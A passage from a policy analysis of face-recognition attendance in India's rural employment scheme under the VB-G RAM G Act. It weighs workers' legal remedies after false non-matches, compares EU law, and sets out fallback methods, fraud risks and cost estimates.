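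This omission could matter because the Aadhaar Act defines authentication as sending a person's number and biometrics to UIDAI's central database for checking. According to LibTech India, NMMS compares the worker's face with a photograph taken at e-KYC. If that comparison happens inside the scheme's own system, it may not count as Aadhaar authentication. The notification would then protect a worker who fails e-KYC, but arguably not when the same worker fails the attendance check.

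### What the new job-scheme law adds

The VB-G RAM G Act requires biometric authentication of workers, officials and transactions, in whatever manner the central government specifies. A schedule to the Act requires an authorised person to record worksite attendance every day "using biometric attendance systems", and provides no exception. But the right to be paid for each day worked comes from section 5 of the Act itself. The schedule describes how to run the scheme, so section 5 should prevail if the two conflict, though a worker would still have to argue this successfully.

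The ministry published draft rules under the Act in the official gazette on 22 May 2026. They included rules on handling complaints (India TV, 2026). On 1 July it adopted three sets of rules, covering the transition from MGNREGA, the payment of wages and allowances, and spending above each state's allocation (Telangana Today, *New VB-G RAM G rules lay out MGNREGS transition framework*, 2026). The complaint rules were not among them. Rules on auditing the scheme were still in draft on 7 August (TaxHeal, *Audit of Scheme Rules 2026 related to VB G RAM G Act*, 2026).

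None of the three sets of rules covers a failed attendance match. The wage rules in The Gazette of India forbid cash payment unless the central government grants an exemption in extraordinary circumstances. They allow ABPS or "alternative authentication mechanisms", so a worker with a faulty Aadhaar link can still receive her money by another electronic route. But officials can no longer hand cash to a worker whose fingerprint fails, as agents did in the Andhra Pradesh smartcard programme, so she has to get it from her bank.

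The transitional rules on e-KYC are less generous than PIB's assurance in May that officials would not refuse anyone work over a pending check. The rule the ministry adopted in July, published in The Gazette of India, treats old job cards as valid if the worker has completed e-KYC. If the worker has not, the central government may decide what to do once it is satisfied that the worker couldn't complete the check "for reasons beyond the control of the worker".

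A false non-match is clearly beyond a worker's control. But under the rule she has no form to fill in and no official to approach, and the central government has no deadline for deciding. The ministry repeated in August that e-KYC was not a condition for asking for work. A court could reconcile that statement with the rule, because the rule never declares the other cards invalid. But a cautious block official could just as easily read the rule the opposite way and send her home.

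### Does the attendance exception cover a false non-match?

In its official answers of May 2026, PIB promised an attendance exception for "genuine cases", under government guidelines. The examples it gave are the network, technical and device problems listed earlier, followed by "other exceptional circumstances". They don't include a face that the software wrongly rejects on a good phone with a good signal.

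A failed match could count as a technical issue or as an exceptional circumstance. Most people at a worksite would probably call it a technical issue, though an engineer might object that nothing has broken, because every matcher rejects some genuine faces at any threshold. "Exceptional circumstance" fits a worker whose match fails once in a season, but it is a strange description for the worker who most needs the exception, the one whose face fails every morning.

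Lawyers also tend to read general words at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before them. Every named example is a fault in the equipment or the connection, so an official could argue that the last phrase covers only similar faults, such as a power cut. But the exception's purpose supports a broader reading. PIB's longer explainer describes it as a way to keep genuine workers from suffering because of technical problems, and a false non-match harms a genuine worker.

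The exception is better read as covering a false non-match. Its wording is broad enough, and the August notification shows that the ministry accepts failure "due to any reason" as grounds for a remedy elsewhere in the same scheme. But this is an inference, and a mate who fears being accused of fraud may not want to rely on it. The phrase "genuine cases" adds to the difficulty, because a failed match puts in dispute whether the worker is genuine.

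The Ministry of Rural Development told Parliament in December 2024 that, under MGNREGA, the District Programme Coordinator, usually the head of the district administration, could upload manual attendance in exceptional circumstances. The new Act repealed MGNREGA together with its orders and guidelines. An order in The Gazette of India lets each state continue its old scheme for up to six months, or until it adopts a new one if that is sooner, so long as nothing in the old scheme is inconsistent with the Act. It is debatable whether manual attendance meets that condition, because a schedule to the Act requires biometric attendance. The six months end at the end of December 2026, and a state could settle the matter by writing an exception for failed matches into its new scheme.

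### Removing a worker from the rolls

A failed match is not a lawful reason to remove anyone from the scheme. The ministry's procedure of January 2025 lets officials remove names only on listed grounds, such as death, permanent migration or a duplicate card. They must publish the names with 30 days' notice, put the list before the village assembly, and hear objections. A worker whose objection fails can appeal. But LibTech India found signs that officials in Andhra Pradesh skipped these safeguards later that year.

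Officials had been deleting job cards on a much looser ground. The minister told Parliament in December 2024 that they had deleted 3.51 million cards since April, and one of the listed reasons was that the household was "not willing to work". They had issued 3.62 million new cards over the same period. The minister added that states could restore the card of a worker who had been removed from the database as unwilling and later wanted work. Restoration lets her ask for work again but does not replace the wages she missed in between.

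The new Act is stricter about cancelling cards. Officials may cancel one only if it is a duplicate, the whole household has left permanently, or every adult listed on it has died. Unwillingness to work is no longer a ground for cancellation. Because the Act itself lists the grounds, a circular can't add to them.

The restriction has gaps, however. It protects the household's card but doesn't cover deleting one adult's name from it, which is how a single worker with worn hands or an old photograph would be removed. It also applies only to the new Gramin Rozgar Guarantee Cards, while many workers still hold MGNREGA job cards. And since a new card lasts three years and needs "due verification" for renewal, an official who can't lawfully cancel it might decline to renew it.

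The January 2025 procedure would fill the first gap if it is still in force. It was a guideline under MGNREGA, so it presumably lapsed with that law, unless a state has continued it under the interim order. The ministry could settle the question by reissuing the procedure under the new Act.

### What can a worker demand?

The table applies the four questions to the main duties.

| Duty | Who must act | By when | What the worker can demand | If nobody acts |
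|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer another way to authenticate (August 2026 notification) | The ministry; no worksite official named | No deadline | Another biometric or a code, where feasible | No penalty stated |
| Use the attendance exception (May 2026 answers) | Left to guidelines | No deadline | Nothing enforceable from the answers alone | No penalty stated |
| Decide cases of failed e-KYC (transitional rules) | Central government | No deadline | A decision at the government's discretion | No penalty stated |
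| Follow the removal procedure (January 2025) | Local officials and the village assembly | 30 days' notice | A hearing and an appeal | Her name may be restored |
| Pay for work done (the Act) | The scheme's authorities | A fortnight after the work | Her full wage | Small compensation if records show the wage as due |
| Deal with a complaint (the Act) | Programme Officer | Seven days | A dated receipt and a written reply | Penalty of up to 10,000 rupees |

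Complaining is therefore the strongest step a worker can take when her match fails. She can describe the problem as unpaid wages, which the Act lists as a subject of complaint, although it doesn't list failed authentication. She can complain orally, and the official must give her a dated acknowledgement, which may be her only proof that she was at the worksite and objected.

The Programme Officer, who runs the scheme in the block, must enter the complaint in a register and dispose of it within seven days. The schedule gives officials seven working days to investigate, by visiting the site or inspecting it, and 15 days to resolve the complaint. An unresolved complaint moves automatically to the next level. Failing to dispose of a complaint in time counts as a breach of the Act.

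Even the shortest of these deadlines is long for an attendance complaint. If the app rejects a worker on Monday and she complains that day, the reply can lawfully arrive the following Monday, after a six-day muster roll has closed. By then an inspector may find different workers at the pond. If she starts at the village council, loses at every stage and appeals each decision the same day, and every official uses the full time allowed, she will wait 105 days for a final answer about one day's wage (15 days for the complaint and 30 for each of three appeals).

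The maximum penalty is ten times what it was under MGNREGA, but the Act doesn't require any of it to go to the worker. Officials of the same scheme or the state government usually decide whether there has been a breach. Each district must also have an ombudsperson, who can hold inquiries and issue awards. The state government also appoints the ombudsperson, but an award could at least require someone to pay the worker.

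### How would European law treat the same check?

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Losing a day's pay would very probably count as such an effect. The exceptions, which include decisions authorised by law, come with safeguards. If the decision is based on biometric data, the organisation needs the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest laid down in law.

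In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision when lenders drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an employer might not escape the rule on such decisions by appointing a supervisor who could overrule a match result but never does.

The GDPR is clearer than the Indian rules on most of the four questions. The organisation that controls the data must act. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the worker can demand human review, give her side and contest the result. She can claim compensation for a breach, and a regulator can fine the organisation up to 20 million euros or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Indian rules are faster on paper, however, because a Programme Officer has seven days to respond, while a European organisation has a month, and sometimes three, to respond to such a request. India's data-protection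 Act of 2023 contains no right against automated decisions.

The EU's AI Act gives limited protection to a worker whose match fails. It classifies many biometric systems as high-risk, which brings duties on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, but it exempts systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who she claims to be. Lawmakers reasoned that this one-to-one verification probably has a minor impact on people's rights compared with scanning crowds who haven't agreed to it. That is sensible for unlocking a phone, but the impact is greater when the check decides whether someone gets paid.

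An attendance system like NMMS might still count as high-risk under other headings of the AI Act, which cover systems that monitor workers' behaviour or make decisions affecting the terms of their work, and systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. NMMS also searches attendance photographs for duplicates, so confirming identity is not its only purpose. A developer would argue that recording who is present does not evaluate anybody. If that argument succeeded, a European worker whom the camera rejected would have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

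## What fallback should automated verification have?

A fallback has to establish whatever the failed check was meant to establish, which differs at each step. For e-KYC, someone has to confirm once that the worker is a real person and that the job card is hers. At the cash agent's counter, she has to show that she owns the account and wants to make the withdrawal. At the worksite, someone has to confirm that she turned up that morning. A code sent to her phone could help her withdraw cash, but it is poor evidence that she is at the worksite.

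### Seven ways to deal with a failed match

A second biometric is the hardest fallback to cheat. An iris scan suits people with worn fingers, and a fingerprint reader would suit workers with undamaged hands whose face scans keep failing. Neither helps someone with fingers and eyes damaged by leprosy, and cataracts or strong sunlight can spoil an iris scan. In the figures given earlier, iris scans failed 2% of the time in Delhi's ration shops and for 8.5% of iris users nationally. The main cost is equipment. The scheme had more than 900,000 active worksites in July 2026, so an iris scanner for each, at an assumed 5,000 rupees, would cost 4.5 billion rupees, or about 0.5% of the year's central budget. Keeping one at each village council office would be cheaper and enough for e-KYC, but not for attendance.

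One-time codes, which the August 2026 notification already allows, cost almost nothing to send, but they help only workers who have a phone, a signal and a number linked to Aadhaar. Many people in Jharkhand had no linked number, and in Delhi's ration shops codes failed 18% of the time. Codes are also easy to misuse for attendance, because a cardholder at home can read hers to the mate over the phone. They are better suited to e-KYC and withdrawals, although a relative who keeps the worker's phone could use one to take her money.

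A worker could also nominate someone to authenticate in her place. This works for food, since it doesn't matter which family member goes to the shop, and it could let a bedridden worker's daughter collect her wages. It requires little beyond the daughter's time. However, it doesn't help people who live alone or don't trust their relatives, and a dishonest nominee can keep the money. In Telangana, village officials authenticated for pensioners with their own fingerprints. A nominee can't verify attendance, because matching the daughter's face would show only that the daughter was at the worksite.

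Checking an Aadhaar card offline, by its QR code and photograph, suits a worksite much better. The worker doesn't need a phone, and the check takes perhaps a minute. But it leaves out workers who have lost their card or have an old one without the secure code. People are also poor at matching strangers to small photographs, though a mate usually knows the workers. The main risk is that a mate keeps a stack of cards and scans them for people who aren't there, much as field assistants in Andhra Pradesh used to hold workers' passbooks. The app should take a fresh photograph with every scan, so someone else can compare it with the card's photograph later.

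A paper register needs no phone, card or signal, so it can include people whom the other methods miss. The rejected worker signs or makes a mark, and two co-workers sign as witnesses. This takes a few minutes of three people's time. It may still fail a newcomer whom nobody knows, or a worker whom the others are afraid to support. A dishonest mate could forge the signatures or use accomplices. The app could make this harder by choosing the witnesses at random from workers whose faces matched that morning. If five of 50 such workers are accomplices, the chance that both witnesses are accomplices is less than 1%. Andhra Pradesh's smartcard programme reduced leakage even though it paid many people against a paper list.

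With a supervisor override, the mate marks the worker present and enters a reason. This is the quickest method, and the worker needs only the mate's goodwill. But a mate can sell overrides to absent cardholders or demand a cut from genuine workers. Krishna district gave village revenue officers a similar power over rations, and only about 2% of recipients in a survey there reported losing rations to a technology failure. The Tribune's opinion article also recommends letting village councils verify people. Giving the decision to someone other than the mate removes some of the temptation, but the worker then has to wait for that person to respond. Logging every override allows later checks. If a mate enters 20 false overrides in a month and inspectors investigate one override in ten at random, they have an 88% chance of picking at least one false one, though they still have to prove it was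 false.

The scheme could also pay first and audit afterwards. This would protect every worker whose attendance someone has recorded, including those with no card or phone, and workers wouldn't have to wait for the checks. The scheme would lose any wrongly paid money it couldn't recover. It should recover this money from the official who approved the false entry, because taking it back from labourers who have already spent it would be harsh. If inspectors detect one false day in 20, the penalty for each false day detected has to exceed 6,000 rupees to make a 300-rupee fraud unprofitable. The new Act's maximum penalty of 10,000 rupees would be enough if officials applied it to each false entry. However, paying first depends on audits taking place, and the scheme's audit rules were still in draft in August.

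Since the October 2026 upgrade, the scheme has instead held wages until officials verify the entries. This makes sense for an entry with a reused photograph, but it is harder to justify when two witnesses saw the worker at the site.

For attendance, these methods probably work best in sequence. The mate first takes another photograph in the shade, then scans the worker's card. If the worker has no card or the comparison is doubtful, two randomly chosen co-workers confirm that she is there. The scheme pays her with everyone else, and inspectors later check a sample of these entries. A worker who fails one check gets another chance at the next, and she can complete all three checks before she starts digging.

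### What would a strict rule save?

LibTech India counted 105.7 million active workers in mid-July 2026. If verification shut out 1% of them for a year, about 1.06 million people would lose their work under the scheme. To compare their losses with the fraud that a strict rule would prevent, suppose that:

- Each active worker would otherwise do 20 days of work a year at 300 rupees a day, earning 6,000 rupees. Twenty days is roughly the average for 2025–26.
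- Without identity checks, people would steal 10% of all wages through false attendance. The ministry assumed savings of 10% when it calculated what Aadhaar had saved the scheme. A strict rule with no fallback stops all of this theft, which is generous to the strict rule.
- A fallback gets four out of five of the excluded workers back into paid work.

The scheme's total wages are then 636 billion rupees. The excluded workers lose 6.4 billion, and the strict rule prevents 63.6 billion in fraud. This ten-to-one advantage depends on comparing the strict rule with having no checks at all. A government can also keep the checks and add a fallback. That restores 5.1 billion rupees in wages, and its cost depends on how much of the fraud returns through the fallback.

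| Share of prevented fraud that returns | Fraud paid (billion rupees) | Wages restored (billion rupees) | Share of fallback days that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 | 5.1 | 20% |
| 8% | 5.1 | 5.1 | 50% |
| 25% | 15.9 | 5.1 | 76% |

The answer therefore depends on how many of the days approved through the fallback are false. A false day costs the scheme as much as a genuine day is worth to the worker, so the fallback restores more than it loses as long as more than half of those days are genuine. The wage and the number of days don't affect this break-even point. For example, Organiser's *Aadhaar-seeding boosts transparency in MGNREGA* (2025), an article in favour of Aadhaar linking, gives more than 2.9 billion person-days for 2024–25, or about 27 for each of today's active workers. Using 27 days instead of 20 would raise every sum in the table by about a third but leave the break-even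 point at 50%.

Inspectors can estimate the share of false days from a sample. Suppose they find that genuine workers need the fallback on 0.8% of workdays, but mates use it on 3.3%. Then about three quarters of its use is false, as in the last row of the table, and the ministry should tighten the rules or investigate the mates who use it most. If mates use it on only 1% of workdays, most of the approved days are probably genuine.

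Losing 6,000 rupees probably hurts a labourer's family more than overpaying by 6,000 rupees hurts the scheme, which is a reason to tolerate more false claims than the break-even number. But money stolen from a limited budget can mean less work for other labourers, and some excluded workers would find other jobs and lose less than 6,000 rupees. Closing the fallback wouldn't save the full amount in the second column of the table, because some cheats would switch to another method, such as a cloned app.

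### Where the parties disagree

The ministry wants to verify everyone and make exceptions for genuine cases. It can point to continuing fraud, and to the large majority of active workers who have completed e-KYC. But the exceptions it developed under MGNREGA covered cases where nobody could upload attendance, not cases where the phone works but fails to match the worker's face.

Hindustan Times' *AI to drive planning, audits, fraud detection under VB-G RAM G* (2026) reports that the ministry also promises human judgement, with AI identifying possible irregularities and people making the final decision on projects. At the worksite, however, the software's rejection of a worker takes effect immediately, and she loses the day's wages unless a person steps in. The ministry could answer much of this criticism by listing a failed match as grounds for an exception and saying who must grant it.

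Muralidharan and colleagues argue that the results of biometric checks depend heavily on the rules for using them and on how governments manage the change. Their main evidence is the contrast between Jharkhand and Andhra Pradesh. They also note that Indian governments have repeatedly suspended major anti-corruption reforms under political pressure, as Jharkhand did. Fallbacks can help an anti-fraud measure survive such pressure, because fewer honest people have a reason to demand its removal.

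A critic can reply that governments in a hurry rarely provide good rules, so it is unrealistic to judge the technology as if they did. Drèze and colleagues give the example of Olasi, a widow living alone whose fingerprints the ration machine can't read. Her dealer used to give her rice anyway, but after reconciliation, any grain he handed out without a record was deducted from his next delivery, so he had little reason to continue. A stricter accounting rule can remove an informal fallback that officials didn't know existed.

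Drèze and colleagues also argue that there were better ways to reduce theft. Leakage from Jharkhand's ration shops fell from 80–85% in survey data from the 2000s to about 20% by early 2017 in areas that did not yet have the fingerprint machines. The researchers credit measures such as computerised records, social audits (public checks of a scheme's accounts) and better public knowledge of what people were owed, none of which involved an obvious trade-off between preventing fraud and avoiding exclusion. This is a good argument for adopting such measures first, but a weaker one against identity checks on wages, since the smartcards did reduce theft in Andhra Pradesh's job scheme.

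LibTech India says that it doesn't oppose verifying the database. It wants a presumption that genuine workers stay in the scheme while officials sort out their records, and proposes five safeguards:

- No worker should lose a job card or access to work solely because e-KYC or face verification is pending or could not be completed.
- Officials should pause deletions until a system of notice, field checks, village scrutiny and time-limited appeals is working.
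- Officials should promptly restore genuine workers who were left out, without making them register again.
- Offline and assisted checks should remain available in villages and at worksites, with repeated chances for migrants.
- Governments should regularly publish figures on deletions and restorations, and allow an independent audit.

An open-ended exemption for workers who can't complete verification would also keep invented workers on the rolls, because they can't complete it either. An official can usually tell real workers from invented ones by visiting the home, because neighbours know whether a labourer exists. The exemption should last until an official has made that visit, and the official should try again if the family says the worker is away for work.

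The NREGA Sangharsh Morcha went further in June 2026, demanding a halt to the whole new law and a fresh consultation on the rules, Nitnaware reported. Its complaints included low wages and unpaid dues as well as face-recognition attendance. Withdrawing compulsory face checks would end false rejections at once but also restore a system in which mates photographed workers without establishing who they were. Suspending the requirement until someone measures how often the checks fail at worksites is easier to defend than abandoning it permanently.

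Others fear that any easy override will let fraud back in. The smartcard experiment partly supports this fear, since the share of ghost households did not fall significantly, perhaps because agents could still pay people without cards. The rural development minister, Shivraj Singh Chouhan, showed a similar concern when he launched the new app, stressing that recording attendance does not automatically release a wage, according to Jagran. However, requiring a strict match still leaves power with dishonest mates, who have allegedly used stored photographs and cloned apps to get past the checks. A false match looks like ordinary attendance, while an override with a fresh photograph, two witnesses and the name of the person who approved it gives an inspector much more to investigate.

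### What should the scheme owe a rejected worker?

When the app fails to match a worker, the mate should record her as present with her identity unconfirmed, and save the photograph, the time, the reason for the failure and the names of the witnesses. Officials can cancel an entry that later proves false, but without an entry an honest worker has almost nothing to support her claim. A dishonest mate could misuse these entries, so the app should keep them separate from ordinary matches and make them easy to audit.

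Someone other than the mate should review each failed verification and reach a decision before the muster roll closes, and the scheme should pay the worker if the reviewer misses that deadline. Otherwise, an official could deny her wage by doing nothing. The reviewer needs the power to phone a witness or ask for another photograph, to avoid the kind of mistake that Uber's reviewers made with Pa Edrissa Manjang's selfie.

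The review workload looks manageable. The scheme provided 77.6 million person-days in July 2026. If 1% of them needed a five-minute review, the work would take about 65,000 hours a month, or roughly 400 full-time staff across India. Home visits would add to this, but only doubtful cases would need them.

Once a worker has an attendance entry and witnesses, the scheme should bear the burden of proving that she was probably absent before it refuses to pay her. Only the scheme holds the photographs, match scores and location data. A failed match is also weak evidence of fraud when impostors are rare. In the earlier example of a worksite that makes 600 checks a week, six of them on impostors, the higher threshold rejects about 36 genuine attempts and all six by impostors, so six out of seven rejections are mistakes. If one check in ten involved an impostor, only about a third of rejections would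 be mistakes. Officials could use good evidence of widespread fraud at a site to meet the burden, but they should not presume that fraud is widespread everywhere.

The ministry should publish failure and override rates together for each district, because either can mislead on its own. A district with many failed matches and few overrides is probably turning genuine workers away. Many overrides with few failed matches would suggest that mates are using overrides for some other purpose. Publishing the rates could tempt officials to hide failures, as some apparently hid unfinished e-KYC by deleting workers. Independent worksite visits and the figures on deletions and restorations that LibTech India proposed would help expose this.

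Before rollout, someone other than the developer should test each major version of the app on manual workers, outdoors and on the phones that mates use. If 300 randomly chosen workers all passed, the testers could be about 95% confident that the true failure rate was below 1%. A clean result from 20 people, the size of Rajasthan's trial with pensioners, would rule out only rates above about 14%. The 300 should come from many worksites, and the testers should test enough older and disabled workers to report those groups' results separately.

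Testing delays protection against fraud. The ministry could reduce the harm from this delay by starting with a few districts and keeping the existing checks elsewhere. It would also learn how the fallback performs before the whole country depends on it.

A worker whom the scheme wrongly rejected should receive her full wage, because she earned it, and a fixed sum if the correction comes late. The 0.05% a day for delayed wages would not cover even one bus fare. Suppose the fixed sum were 100 rupees for each day of work that officials failed to correct before the roll closed. Even if they missed the deadline for 1% of the 2.11 billion person-days worked in 2025–26, the payments would total about 2.1 billion rupees, or 0.2% of the central budget for 2026–27. Some people might claim for days they never worked, so the scheme should normally require an attendance entry from the day itself, and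 accept other evidence if the mate refused to make one. The authority that caused the failure should pay from its own budget. The ministry should pay for a faulty matcher, which it can fix, and a state should pay if its reviewers were late.
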